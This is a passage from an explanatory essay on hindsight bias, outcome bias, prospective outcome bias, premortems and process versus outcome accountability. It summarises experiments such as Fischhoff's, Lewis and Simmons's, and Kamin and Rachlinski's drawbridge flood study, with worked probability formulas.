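| Outcome 3 | 23.4 | 34.1 | 34.9 | 11.5 |
| Outcome 4 (the true one) | 34.4 | 46.1 | 52.8 | 18.4 |

Trying to ignore the result did not help in this case. Across all four events, it lowered the average difference from 10.8 points to 9.2, a reduction small enough to be due to chance.

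The war is the best-known example of hindsight bias, but the bias barely appeared there on the stricter measure. Students who were told that the British had won, and tried to ignore it, gave a British victory a probability of 29.8%, almost the same as the 29.4% from students who weren't told the result. The bias averaged only about one percentage point across the war's four possible endings, compared with about 12 points for the other three events. The only explanation Fischhoff could suggest was sampling error, which is plausible because only 15 to 21 students read each version.

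Fischhoff also asked students to rate, on a seven-point scale, how relevant each fact in the account was to the outcome. In one group, students who had read that the British won rated the officers' hard-won caution 5.78, compared with 4.11 among those who had read that the Gurkhas won and 4.28 among those not told the outcome. So knowing the result also changes which facts people think the decision maker should have noticed.

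### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into three forms, which they sum up as "I said it would happen", "It had to happen" and "I knew it would happen".

People can misremember their own forecasts once they learn what happened. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not.

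Forgetting explains part of hindsight bias. According to Roese and Vohs, a larger part is that people fit new information into what they already know, which strengthens the memories that agree with it. In an experiment they describe, people who learned that a company's shares had risen or fallen mostly thought of things that fitted the change. Someone who can't recall an old forecast then has to reconstruct it from this altered set of memories.

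Inevitability is a belief about the world, that things could hardly have turned out otherwise. Roese and Vohs attribute it mainly to people's efforts to explain what happened. People can see beforehand that a situation might lead to many results, but once they know the result, they tend to trace it to one or a few causes. Fischhoff compares this to solving a maze backwards, which hides the places where someone starting at the entrance could have got lost. Even a surprising result can come to seem inevitable if people find a good explanation for it.

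Foreseeability is a person's belief that they could have predicted the result. One proposed cause is that when an explanation comes to mind easily, people assume it is certain. In several experiments, people who had to give two explanations for a result showed more hindsight bias than people who had to give ten, presumably because ten are hard to think of. This difference disappeared when the experimenters encouraged people to blame the difficulty on something irrelevant, such as the lighting in the room.

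People's motives also affect how foreseeable a result seems to them. Some studies find less hindsight bias after bad results and others find more. One explanation that Roese and Vohs discuss is that people who felt in control protect themselves by saying nobody could have seen the failure coming, while bystanders flatter themselves by saying they saw it coming. After Benjamin Netanyahu lost Israel's 1999 election, for example, his disappointed supporters showed more hindsight bias than his opponents. If this explanation is right, people who rate someone else's work are especially prone to hindsight bias after failures, because they are bystanders.

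This division helps to organize the findings, but Roese and Vohs admit that there is little evidence so far that the three forms are separate. The slogans are also exaggerations, because hindsight usually makes a result seem more likely than it was without making it seem certain. Only 2.1% of the informed students in Fischhoff's first experiment gave the reported result a probability of 100%. Fessel, Epstude and Roese (2009), in *Hindsight bias redefined*, found that people looking back knew they had been uncertain, and called the popular name "knew it all along effect" a misnomer.

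### How large is the effect, and does it replicate?

Two meta-analyses found that hindsight bias is modest on average. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing a result and thinking it likely. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found a difference of 0.39 standard deviations. These results are similar, because a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations when the groups are equal in size.

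If the estimates in both groups follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.39 means that a randomly chosen informed person gives a higher estimate than a randomly chosen uninformed one about 61% of the time. With no bias, the figure would be 50%. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham also estimated what share of people might decide differently because of the bias. Their lower limit was zero, and their upper limit was between 7% and 27%, depending on how familiar the task was and what people learned about the result.

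Both analyses found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, than for other material. Judgments of decisions resemble case histories more than trivia quizzes, so the overall average effect may be too high for them. The earlier analysis linked expertise to less bias, but according to Roese and Vohs, Guilbault and colleagues found no relation when they defined expertise more strictly.

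Most studies in the later analysis were published, and researchers are more likely to publish an effect than its absence. Repeating the original experiments with large samples is a better test of the effect's size. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), Chen and colleagues repeated Fischhoff's second experiment, in which people try to ignore the result, with 890 participants. They found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations, larger than either meta-analysis would suggest.

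They also repeated an experiment from *On the psychology of experimental surprises* (Slovic and Fischhoff, 1977), a paper on why people so often dismiss research findings as obvious. Participants read descriptions of scientific studies. Some learned the first result and estimated how likely repetitions were to agree with it. Others didn't know the result and made the same estimate for each possible result.

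People who knew the result of the first trial were more confident that it would be repeated than people who were asked to suppose the same result. The two groups should have agreed, because the chance that later trials will match the first is the same whether the first has happened or is only imagined. Chen and colleagues found the same effect, at 0.40 standard deviations, with 608 participants, according to *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, a page about the study in FORRT's atlas of replications. Hindsight can therefore distort forecasts as well as judgments of the past.

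Later attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have been less successful. In *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) report a preregistered replication with 431 people in Brazil, which found no significant difference between informed and uninformed judgments. The pooled difference across all comparisons was only 0.12 standard deviations. The abstract gives a confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.37, which is not centred on 0.12, so there may be a misprint, but even the upper end is well below 0.60.

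The atlas's page on the 1975 paper, FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one more failed replication, by Pinto in 2024. Both failed replications also looked at symptoms of depression, so they may come from related projects and not be independent.

Blank and colleagues offer a less direct challenge in a 2026 study, which Rubin discusses in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*. They asked 351 researchers presenting conference posters how expected their results seemed. If hindsight makes results seem expected, researchers who had preregistered should have been less affected, because they had a record of their plans made beforehand. But preregistration made no difference (a correlation of −0.01), and Blank and colleagues concluded that psychologists had overestimated how general hindsight bias is. The test is weak, though, because the presenters chose whether to preregister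 and nobody measured their expectations in advance.

The bias is probably real, given the hundreds of measurements in the meta-analyses and one large, successful replication. But its size varies too much with the material and the participants for a single number to be a reliable estimate. Fischhoff's results also ranged from about one point for the war to about 12 for the other events.

### The curse of knowledge

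In a third experiment, Fischhoff asked 94 students to guess the answers of other students who didn't know the result. Only some of the 94 had read a result themselves. In 14 of 16 comparisons, those who had read one guessed higher probabilities for it than those who had not, by 8.7 points on average. They also expected the other students to have noticed the same relevant facts that they themselves could see only in hindsight.

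People who know something can't fully reproduce the view of someone who doesn't, a problem psychologists and economists call the curse of knowledge. For example, a teacher may no longer be able to tell which parts of a subject are hard for beginners. Bernstein (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward*, treats hindsight bias as one of a family of errors that arise because people find it hard to set aside what only they know.

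This experiment also helps to answer Hedden's objection that people can reasonably learn from a result what the evidence supported. A student who learns from the result that the facts favoured one side might suppose that other students had partly noticed this. But the student's guess about them should change much less than the student's own estimate, because readers of a short account are unreliable judges of what it supports. In Sanchirico's urn example, the reasonable change in the estimate of what another group had seen was half as large as the change in the estimate about the urn. In Fischhoff's experiments, the change in guesses about others was about 80% as large as the change in students' own estimates (8.7 points against 10.8). The comparison is rough, since the figures come from different students, but it suggests that informed students overestimated how much the uninformed had noticed.

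In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff describes the bias as a failure to realize how much seeing an event has changed one's view of the world. People can't correct for that influence if they don't know how large it is, so it is not surprising that telling them to ignore a result has little effect.

### Judging fault after a flood

Courts often ask what someone should have foreseen. Bernstein describes an Italian court that in 2012 sentenced a group of scientists and a former official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public of an earthquake that killed 300 people. An appeals court later cleared the scientists. Nobody can measure how much hindsight affected the original verdict, because that would require rerunning the trial without the earthquake.

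Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, ran an experiment that allowed such a comparison. It used a common legal test of negligence, the Hand formula. Someone who fails to take a precaution is negligent if the precaution would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability:

$$B < P \times L$$

Here *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose employing a bridge operator for the winter costs $100,000 and a flood would cause $1 million of damage. The city should then hire the operator if the chance of a flood is above 10%. The law requires jurors to use the probability that the city should have estimated beforehand, but they may substitute one inflated by hindsight. In Fischhoff's first experiment, reporting a result doubled, on average, the odds that people gave it. The same doubling would raise an estimate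 of 7% to about 13%, and jurors would then find the city negligent for a reasonable decision not to hire the operator.

The participants were 76 Stanford students, who watched slides and listened to a recording of about half an hour. In one version, a city committee was deciding whether to hire an operator for a new drawbridge during the winter, when no ships used the river. An operator could raise the bridge if ice and debris threatened to collect under it and cause a flood. In the other versions, the city had decided against hiring one, the river had flooded, and the owner of a damaged bakery was suing. All versions used the same actors in matching parts and presented six witnesses in the same order. All participants had to apply a threshold probability derived from the Hand formula.

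According to Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023), 24% of the participants who judged beforehand thought the city should hire an operator, while 56.9% of those who judged after the flood thought it should have hired one. These percentages fit 6 people out of 25 and 29 out of 51. With so few people, a rough calculation puts the true gap anywhere between about 11 and 54 percentage points. The participants who knew about the flood also gave higher estimates of its probability, and a warning from the judge about hindsight made no significant difference.

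Some of the gap may have other causes. The committee hearing was about spending public money and the trial was about compensating a victim, so people might have applied different standards even if they estimated the risk equally. People judging the trial also learned that a barge had broken loose and blocked the river under the bridge, a vivid detail that the committee had no reason to consider. But real trials have both features too, so a city that makes a reasonable choice can expect a harsher judgment if the flood comes, whichever causes explain the gap.

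### Two routes from a result to a rating

The flood experiment does not show whether people blamed the city because they thought the flood had been likely or simply because it had happened. Baron and Hershey diagrammed two ways a result can affect how people rate a decision. In the first, the result changes how likely people think it was, and this changes their rating. Hindsight bias works this way. In the second, the result affects the rating directly, even if people's view of the odds stays the same.

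A simple equation makes the difference clearer. Let *q* be the probability of success that a judge believes the decision maker faced, *b* how much the rating rises for each percentage point of *q*, and *c* the direct effect of a good result compared with a bad one. The gap in ratings between a success and a failure is then:

$$\text{gap} = b\,(q_{\text{after success}} - q_{\text{after failure}}) + c$$

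Suppose that people who hear that an operation succeeded estimate its chance of success at 92%, while people who hear that the patient died estimate it at 80%. If each percentage point raises their rating of the decision by a quarter of a point, and the result directly adds three points to the difference between the groups, their ratings will differ by 0.25 × 12 + 3, or six points. Half of this difference comes from the estimated odds and half directly from the result, but an experimenter who sees only the ratings can't separate the two effects.

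If the experimenter tells everyone that the chance of success was 92%, and everyone accepts this, *q* is the same in both versions. The first term is then zero, and the remaining three-point gap is the direct effect. This is why Baron and Hershey stated the odds in their bypass case, and why their results are evidence of more than hindsight bias.

The method depends on people believing the stated odds, which is easier with a fair roulette wheel than with an operation. The effect of winning on how people rate gambles is therefore some of the clearest evidence for the direct route.

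Baron and Hershey also discuss an experiment by Mitchell and Kalb (1981), who did not tell participants the odds. Nurses read about a colleague's carelessness, such as leaving a bed rail down, which either did no harm or led to a fall. Nurses who read about a bad result thought it had been more likely and held the colleague more responsible. But among nurses who read about the same result, those who thought it more likely did not assign significantly more responsibility. Mitchell and Kalb concluded that the difference in estimated likelihood did not explain the difference in responsibility. This is suggestive, but responsibility is not the same as decision quality, and the nurses might reasonably have inferred something from a fall about how alert the patient was.

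The effect sizes do not clearly show which route is more important. With the odds stated, Aiyer and colleagues found gaps of 0.77 to 1.10 standard deviations, two to three times the average hindsight effect in the meta-analyses. But those gaps are between a success and a death, while hindsight studies usually compare people who know a result with people who know none. If success and death each accounted for half of the gap, each would contribute about 0.4 to 0.55, much closer to the hindsight figures. The measures also differ, since Aiyer and colleagues compared ratings and the hindsight studies compared probabilities.

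Outside the laboratory, people who evaluate a decision are rarely told the odds. Someone who reviews an AI agent's work after a failure must estimate how risky each step looked at the time, and knowing about the failure can bias both that estimate and the rating of the work.

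## How an expected result changes judgment before anything has happened

Outcome bias and hindsight bias both arise when the judge already knows the result. But people can often predict a result. Baron and Hershey found that people rate decisions higher after good results, so people may also be drawn to decisions that they expect good results to follow, even if those decisions will do little to bring the results about.

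Lewis and Simmons (2020) named this tendency in *Prospective Outcome Bias* and tested it in nine experiments. At first they confidently predicted that people would be keener on raising a chance of success from 10% to 20% than from 80% to 90%, because the first change doubles the chance and the second looks like a small improvement. They dropped this prediction after one pilot study showed it was wrong.

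### Paying for success that was likely anyway

Prospective outcome bias means favouring a costly decision more than its effect on the chance of a good result justifies, because one expects that result to follow. Lewis and Simmons attribute it to how people expect to feel afterwards. Someone who pays to improve her chances in a prize draw will feel fine about the fee if she wins, even if she would have won without paying, but will feel she wasted the money if she loses. Because she foresees this, she is more willing to pay when she is likely to win.

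The theory applies mainly to decisions that cost something. A person who buys no extra raffle tickets and then loses can still say she saved money. She doesn't need a win to justify not buying, so the expected result has much less influence on how she feels about that option.

Lewis and Simmons put the theory into a formula:

$$\text{willingness to invest} = (1 - w) \times \Delta E(S) + w \times E(S)$$

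Here *E(S)* is the expected value of the person's chances after paying, which is the prize multiplied by the final probability of winning it. *ΔE(S)* is how much of that value the payment adds, and *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. Someone with a *w* of zero pays exactly what the improvement is worth.

Suppose that *w* is 0.2 and the prize is $10. Moving from an 80% chance to a 90% chance adds $1 of expected value and leaves the person with chances worth $9. Moving from 10% to 20% also adds $1, but the final chances are worth only $2. The formula gives:

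$$\text{80\% to 90\%: } 0.8 \times \$1 + 0.2 \times \$9 = \$2.60$$

$$\text{10\% to 20\%: } 0.8 \times \$1 + 0.2 \times \$2 = \$1.20$$

A little algebra makes the error easier to see. The final value is the value the person started with, *E₀(S)*, plus the improvement, so the formula is equivalent to:

$$\text{willingness to invest} = \Delta E(S) + w \times E_0(S)$$

People pay what the improvement is worth, plus a fraction of what they already had. In the first case, they already had chances worth $8, so they overpay by $1.60. In the second, they already had chances worth $1, so they overpay by 20 cents.

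| Prize | Change in the chance of winning | Value of the improvement | Value already held | Predicted payment (*w* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0% to 10% | $1 | $0 | $1.00 |
| $10 | 10% to 20% | $1 | $1 | $1.20 |
| $10 | 80% to 90% | $1 | $8 | $2.60 |
| $100 | 89% to 90% | $1 | $89 | $18.80 |

The last row is implausible. Taken literally, the formula also implies that someone with an 89% chance of winning $100 would pay $17.80 for no improvement. Lewis and Simmons saw this problem and suggested that *w* shrinks towards zero as the improvement does. They did not specify how fast, so the formula predicts which of two equally valuable improvements people will prefer better than it predicts how much they will pay.

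### Raffle tickets and typing

The theory assumes that people judge a costly decision by what follows it, even when the decision made no difference. Study 1 tested this with 403 people recruited online. They imagined entering a raffle with 100 numbered tickets for a $200 gift card and paying $10 for ten extra numbers. The winning number was 50. In one version they had started with numbers 1 to 60, so they would have won without the extra numbers. In the other they had started with 1 to 30 and lost even with the extra numbers.

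The purchase was a good one in both versions because it cost $10 and added ten percentage points to the chance of winning $200, which was worth $20. On a seven-point scale, participants rated it 4.59 on average after the win and 3.18 after the loss.

The two versions also differed in the starting chance of winning, which was 60% in one and 30% in the other. Some of the gap could therefore come from a feeling that buying tickets is wiser when one already holds many, regardless of which number is drawn. Starting everyone with the same number of tickets would have ruled this out. But the assumption doesn't depend on this study, because the earlier gambling experiments found outcome bias with the odds held fixed.

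In Study 2, the 158 participants had a chance to win 15 small but real prizes, including gift cards, biscuits and pens. They could raise their chance of winning each prize by typing "ab" a set number of times, and the computer would hold one of the draws at the end. For a $5 Amazon gift card, typing it 110 times would raise the chance either from 3% to 15% or from 85% to 97%. The computer chose at random which version each person saw. Participants had already practised the typing, so they knew how dull it was.

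The odds that a participant agreed to type were 3.45 times as high when the chance of winning was already good. For example, if 40% of people would type when their chances were low, about 70% would type for the same gain when their chances were high.

In Study 3, Lewis and Simmons offered 103 participants a small bonus in exchange for a lower chance of winning a prize. Participants were more likely to refuse the bonus when their chance of winning was high (odds ratio 2.22). In Study 4, 392 people said how much they would pay to improve their chances of winning larger prizes, such as a phone or a trip to Paris, with the probabilities drawn at random. They again offered more when the chances were high, and the difference grew as the probabilities became more extreme.

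Study 5 used imagined situations with higher stakes. In one of its eight scenarios, a painful treatment would lower a patient's risk of death either from 96% to 91% or from 9% to 4%. In another, an expensive lawyer would improve the chance of winning a lawsuit by three percentage points. The 422 participants were more willing to act when the prospects were already good, though the odds ratio was only 1.48.

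Some of that preference may be sensible. Someone who will probably collect damages can more easily afford an expensive lawyer, so a person who cares only about money could reasonably pay a little more when likely to win. This can't explain the typing experiment, because nobody in it stood to win enough to change what their time was worth.

### Regret, waste and the feel of probabilities

Studies 6 to 9 test whether something other than prospective outcome bias could produce these choices. One possible explanation is that people hate finding out that they wasted their effort. In Study 2, participants who typed and won never learned whether the typing had mattered, while those who typed and lost knew that it hadn't. Losing is more common when the chance of winning is low, so people who wanted to avoid that discovery had a reason to save their effort for when the chance was high.

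Study 6 removed this difference. The computer drew a number from 1 to 100, and participants won if it was no higher than their percentage chance. They knew in advance that they would see the number and learn whether their decision to type had changed the result. For someone who typed to raise their chance from 80% to 90%, for example, typing changed the result only if the number was between 81 and 90. The chance of learning that the effort was wasted was therefore the same at high and low probabilities of winning.

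The 181 participants still preferred to improve high chances, with an odds ratio of 2.11, so regret and waste aversion can't fully explain the preference. The effect was smaller than in Study 2, which suggests that both may have contributed there, but the comparison is rough because the two studies had different participants.

Another possible explanation is that the difference between 91% and 97% feels larger to people than the difference between 3% and 9%, a kind of distortion called probability weighting. The earlier studies used high and low probabilities that were equally far from 50%, which ruled out symmetrical weighting but left asymmetrical weighting possible.

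In Study 7, Lewis and Simmons asked 140 people how much they would pay to raise a chance from, say, 3% to 9% or from 91% to 97%. They also asked how much the participants would pay to enter each of four separate draws, with chances of 3%, 9%, 91% and 97%. If people are simply more sensitive to high probabilities, the gap between their prices for the 91% and 97% draws should be larger than the gap between their prices for the 3% and 9% draws, by as much as their offers for the two increases differ. Prospective outcome bias predicts no such difference between the gaps, because a person who enters a draw starts with nothing, as in the first row of the table above.

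When asked directly, participants offered to pay about 45 cents more to improve a high chance than a low one. When Lewis and Simmons calculated the same difference from the separate prices, it was only six cents, which could be random variation. Probability weighting therefore accounts for perhaps a seventh of the effect. The result also counts against the idea that people work harder as they get closer to a goal, because according to Lewis and Simmons that idea predicts the same pattern as probability weighting.

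Study 7 does not rule out a simpler explanation. People asked to price an increase from 91% to 97% may start from the value of a 97% chance and subtract too little for the 91% chance they already have. Their answers would then fit the formula even if they had not anticipated any feelings. Participants had to confirm that they were pricing an increase, but they could have understood this and still given too much weight to 97%, the most attractive number in the question.

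In Study 8, Lewis and Simmons asked 373 people how likely they would be to act in scenarios like those of Study 5, and then how they would feel about having acted if things went well or badly. On a seven-point scale, participants rated themselves 0.44 points more likely to act when their chances of success were already high. This preference grew by 0.17 points for each extra point of difference between how they expected to feel after success and after failure. People who expected to feel the same either way showed no such preference.

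The theory predicts this correlation, and the subtraction error doesn't obviously predict it. But each person gave both answers about the same scenario, one after the other, so someone who tends to use the ends of a rating scale could score high on both measures even if they were unrelated. Lewis and Simmons also departed from their registered plan in how they calculated expected feelings, although they report that the planned calculation gives a significant result too.

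The last study tested the other prediction in the table, that people prefer a small improvement in the chance of a large prize to a large improvement in the chance of a small one. The 114 participants could, for example, type "ab" 50 times to raise their chance of winning 10 cents by 25 percentage points, or to raise their chance of winning 50 cents by five points. Both improvements add two and a half cents to expected winnings. The odds of agreeing to type were 2.37 times as high for the larger prizes. Some people may have thought 10 cents was not worth the effort, but choosing by the size of the prize and ignoring how little the typing adds is close to what the theory describes.

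### Choices are not ratings

Nearly all of these experiments measured what participants themselves would do or pay. Participants in Study 1 rated how good a decision was, but the story already included the winning number. No participant in the nine studies had to rate another person's decision before learning its outcome.

If paying and then losing would make someone miserable, it may be sensible for them to avoid paying when a loss is likely, and calling that a bias is a little harsh. An outside judge won't feel the loss, so they don't have this reason. The effect should therefore be weaker in people who rate others' decisions if it depends on anticipating one's own feelings, but almost unchanged if it comes from giving too much weight to the probable outcome. Lewis and Simmons's experiments don't settle which explanation is right.

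Burns, Caruso and Bartels had 472 people imagine a game in which a stranger chose one of three dice, which mostly produced selfish, fair or generous payments respectively. Some participants judged a past choice and others a future one, with either a good or a bad result. The study found that people see future acts as more intentional, and more deserving of punishment, than past ones. So people readily judge others for things that haven't happened yet. This evidence is only partly relevant here, because it concerns intention and punishment rather than decision quality.

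The evidence for prospective outcome bias is strong for a young idea. Lewis and Simmons preregistered all nine studies, and the effect appeared with effort, money, real draws and written scenarios. The main weakness is that a single team ran all the studies, so a replication by other researchers would be more useful than another variation on the same design.

### Imagining makes it seem likelier

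Lewis and Simmons gave their participants the probabilities. In most real decisions, people have to estimate them, and imagining a result can change the estimate.

Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, a prestigious match at the end of the season. But they did not predict a better win-loss record, which is odd if they had come to think the team was stronger.

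Carroll attributed the effect to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. Other psychologists had found that people who *explain* an imagined event come to expect it. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes the first such experiment, by Ross, Lepper and colleagues in 1977. Participants read case histories of psychiatric patients and explained in writing why a patient might later have, for example, committed suicide or given money to the Peace Corps. Although they knew the event was invented, they thought the patient more likely to do what they had explained. In Carroll's experiments, students who both imagined and explained the event made the same predictions as those who only imagined it, so an explanation may not be necessary.

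Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, proposed an explanation for both findings. To explain or imagine something, people temporarily assume it is true and ask how well it fits the evidence. This assumption changes what information they look for and leads them to interpret what they find in its favour. They then fail to ask how well the evidence fits other possibilities. On this view, any task that requires people to treat a possibility as true will raise their confidence in it.

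This resembles what happens in hindsight, when people rearrange the facts around the result they know. But an experimenter who asks half the students to imagine Carter winning gives them no new information about the election, so their change in judgment cannot be defended as sensible updating on a result.

The effect can last. Hirt and Markman cite work by Anderson in which people who had been led to explain a theory were still more confident in it a week later. They also cite studies in which explaining an outcome affected later evaluations and behaviour as well as estimates of likelihood. In one, by Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter, homeowners who had imagined enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe when they got the chance.

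Imagining a result may also change what people remember of the evidence. In an experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Imagining a Positive Outcome Biases Subsequent Memories*, participants imagined how an event would go before learning from a story how it turned out. Two days later, those who had imagined it going well were more likely to falsely remember good details that had not been in the story. Imagining that it would go badly had no apparent effect on memory.

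Imagining an event doesn't always change expectations, though. *A Terrible Future* reports an experiment in which people who imagined future terrorist attacks did not see terrorism as riskier than a control group did. The researchers checked whether participants had found their imagined attacks unrealistic, but perceived realism was unrelated to perceived risk. They suggest that most people already have a vivid picture of a terrorist attack from the news, so imagining another adds little. This would fit the availability heuristic, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results.

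Imagining a result also seems to affect judgment less than knowing it. Slovic and Fischhoff's experiment on repeated trials, described earlier, suggests this. So it would be wrong to assume that imagining a result has as large an effect as ordinary outcome or hindsight bias.

### Assuming that a plan has failed

In a premortem, a team deliberately imagines that its project has already failed and lists the reasons why. The scientific evidence usually cited for premortems is a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. Collins reports in *The premortem* that participants who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than those who considered that it might happen.

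Collins points out that popular accounts have changed this finding. In a well-known 2007 article, the psychologist Gary Klein wrote that the technique improves people's ability to *correctly* identify reasons by 30%. Mitchell and colleagues counted the reasons but did not assess their quality. Certainty led people to list more reasons, but it may have done so only because it made them willing to write down weaker ones.

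In a later experiment summarized by Collins, Veinott and colleagues (2010) had 178 students assess a plan for a lockdown during a flu outbreak. Those who imagined that the plan had already failed lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed its pros and cons, or only its cons. Listing the cons also directs attention to what might go wrong, so assuming that failure is certain seems to have a separate effect.

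Gallop and Bischoff (2016) looked at the quality of the risks teams identified, giving 101 experienced managers and engineers a case about fitting a new fuse to a torpedo. A panel of experts, who didn't know which method each team had used, judged that the premortem teams identified more risks that were both creative and plausible than the brainstorming teams did. This is encouraging, but a premortem usually differs from brainstorming in other ways too, such as having people write down their reasons alone before anyone speaks.

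Whether people imagine success or failure also affects the kinds of reasons they give. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies in which 2,345 people made predictions about basketball or fantasy football, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Some imagined doing badly, others imagined doing well, and all listed reasons. Those who imagined failure were less confident, but they also blamed more of the failure on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. They were no more likely to act to improve their results.

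These people were judging themselves and had an obvious motive to blame the weather. Someone imagining another person's failure has no such motive and might blame that person instead. In both cases the reasons depend on which ending the person was asked to imagine, although the evidence about the football season or the health goal was the same.

### What an imagined result can't add

A judge can learn something from a real result. In the earlier example of the two treatments, a failure lowered the probability that the doctor had been careful from 0.70 to 0.37, and a success raised it to 0.78.

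Now suppose that the treatment is still under way. The judge can work out that 19% of treatments fail and 81% succeed, and can imagine either ending. The average of the two possible judgments, weighted by how likely each ending is, comes to:

$$0.19 \times 0.37 + 0.81 \times 0.78 \approx 0.70$$

The rules of probability require a judge's expected revisions to cancel out on average, because otherwise the judge should have made them already. A judge who imagines both possible outcomes and weights them correctly by probability will therefore keep the original rating.

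Judges go wrong when they imagine only one outcome. A judge who imagines the treatment failing, and then treats the doctor as if it had failed, will lower the probability that the doctor took care from 0.70 to 0.37. Imagining only success causes a smaller error in this example, raising the probability by eight percentage points. The probability should stay at 0.70 in both cases, because an imagined outcome reflects what the judge already believes and adds no evidence about the doctor.

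Hedden points out, however, that people don't always know what their evidence supports. Thinking through a possible failure can reveal a consequence the judge had overlooked or a fact somebody had kept quiet about. Collins retells Klein's example of a team developing software for planning air campaigns. During a premortem, a previously silent member revealed that the software would not run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. The developers then adopted a shortcut they had been reluctant to mention.

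Imagining the failure prompted that person to speak, but the evidence against the plan was the fact about the laptops, which would have counted just as much if it had come up another way. A real failure can be evidence that something was wrong even when nobody can yet say what, but a judge who only imagines a failure and finds no new reason to expect it should not change their estimate of how likely it is.

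## How answering for process or for results changes people's judgment

The biases described so far affect people who judge decisions, but expecting to be judged may also change how people think while they are deciding. Asking people about their methods could therefore make their decisions better or worse, even if nobody reads the answers.

Lerner and Tetlock's *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999) defines accountability as the expectation that one may have to justify one's beliefs, feelings and actions to others. Psychologists quote this definition more often than any other, according to Sluga's dissertation *Hour of Judgment*. Under process accountability, a weather forecaster might have to explain to an editor which maps and models she used, whatever the weather turned out to be. Under outcome accountability, she might only have to show how often it rained when she said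 it would.

Experiments that compare process and outcome accountability often also vary whether participants have to explain themselves. Process-accountable participants usually expect to explain their reasoning in writing or in an interview. Some outcome-accountable participants expect to explain their results, but others expect only a score or a bonus and never have to explain anything.

### When having to explain helps

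Tetlock has studied accountability since the 1980s, and in an interview with Government Executive (2017) he said that most forms of it do not improve judgment. Accountability helps only when people know before they decide that they will have to answer for the decision, and when they respect the audience but do not know its views. They also must not feel pressure to defend something they have already said or done.

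Sluga describes some of the experiments behind these conditions. When Tetlock asked people for their positions on controversial social issues, those who knew their audience's views tended to shift towards those views, while those who didn't know them showed more complex thinking in their private notes. In another experiment, having to justify a judgment made people less likely to give too much weight to the evidence they saw first, but only if they knew about the requirement before seeing any evidence. People who learn of it after deciding tend to look for arguments to defend themselves.

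Tetlock's explanation is that people want approval and want to avoid mental effort, and agreeing with their audience achieves both. When people don't know what the audience thinks, they can't do this and have to anticipate objections instead.

Professionals respond to their audiences too. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about advertising copy with staff from advertising agencies. Accountability could lead them to emphasize what was acceptable to the people they answered to rather than the most accurate information. A review by Hall (2015) cites studies that link accountability to age stereotyping, wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations.

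### The early case for process accountability

In the best-known early experiment on process and outcome accountability, Simonson and Staw (1992) studied escalating commitment, the tendency to put more money into a failing project after choosing it. Business students made an investment decision, learned that it had gone badly and then decided how much more to invest. Those who expected to answer for their decision strategy put less into the failing option, while those who expected to answer for the outcome tended to put in more.

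Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) asked participants to estimate how likely other people were to hold certain attitudes. The process group expected questions about how they had made their judgments. The outcome group expected the experimenters to compare their answers with a statistical model's predictions, and could earn a bonus.

The experiment measured the calibration and discrimination of people's probability judgments. Calibration means that things someone calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to things that are true than to things that are false. If half the students in a class support a policy, someone who gives every student a 50% chance of supporting it is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish supporters from opponents. Giving every supporter 90% and every opponent 60% would distinguish them perfectly, but those probabilities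 are badly calibrated.

Reviewers disagree about what Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found. Sluga reports that process accountability led to more accurate probability judgments than outcome accountability. But Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, report that overall accuracy did not improve and that process-accountable participants used irrelevant information more often. By their account, process accountability improved only calibration in the first experiment and only discrimination in the second, which suggests that it does not reliably improve either skill.

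One explanation for the advantage of process accountability is that people who must describe their reasoning pay more attention to it and criticize it before anyone else can. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates proposed stress as another explanation. People can control their method but not their results, so having to answer for results may make them anxious and their thinking rigid. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates also compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, which gives him a reason to try but doesn't tell him how to do it.

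The evidence that stress explains the difference is poor. Sluga found only one study that had measured it, by Häusser and colleagues, and stress was about the same under both kinds of accountability. The idea that process accountability gives people guidance isn't much better supported, because most experimenters deliberately avoid telling participants what a good process is. The evidence for attention is stronger but mixed. Dalla Via and colleagues tracked people's eye movements and found that they searched harder for information under process accountability, but Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found no difference in how much information people looked up.

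Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, suggest that the process groups may have felt more respected, because an interview about someone's reasoning implies that their views are interesting and a bonus for the right answer does not. They argue that even small changes in wording can matter, such as "we ask that you explain" instead of "you will be required to explain". If they are right, some of the apparent benefit of process accountability comes from being treated with courtesy.

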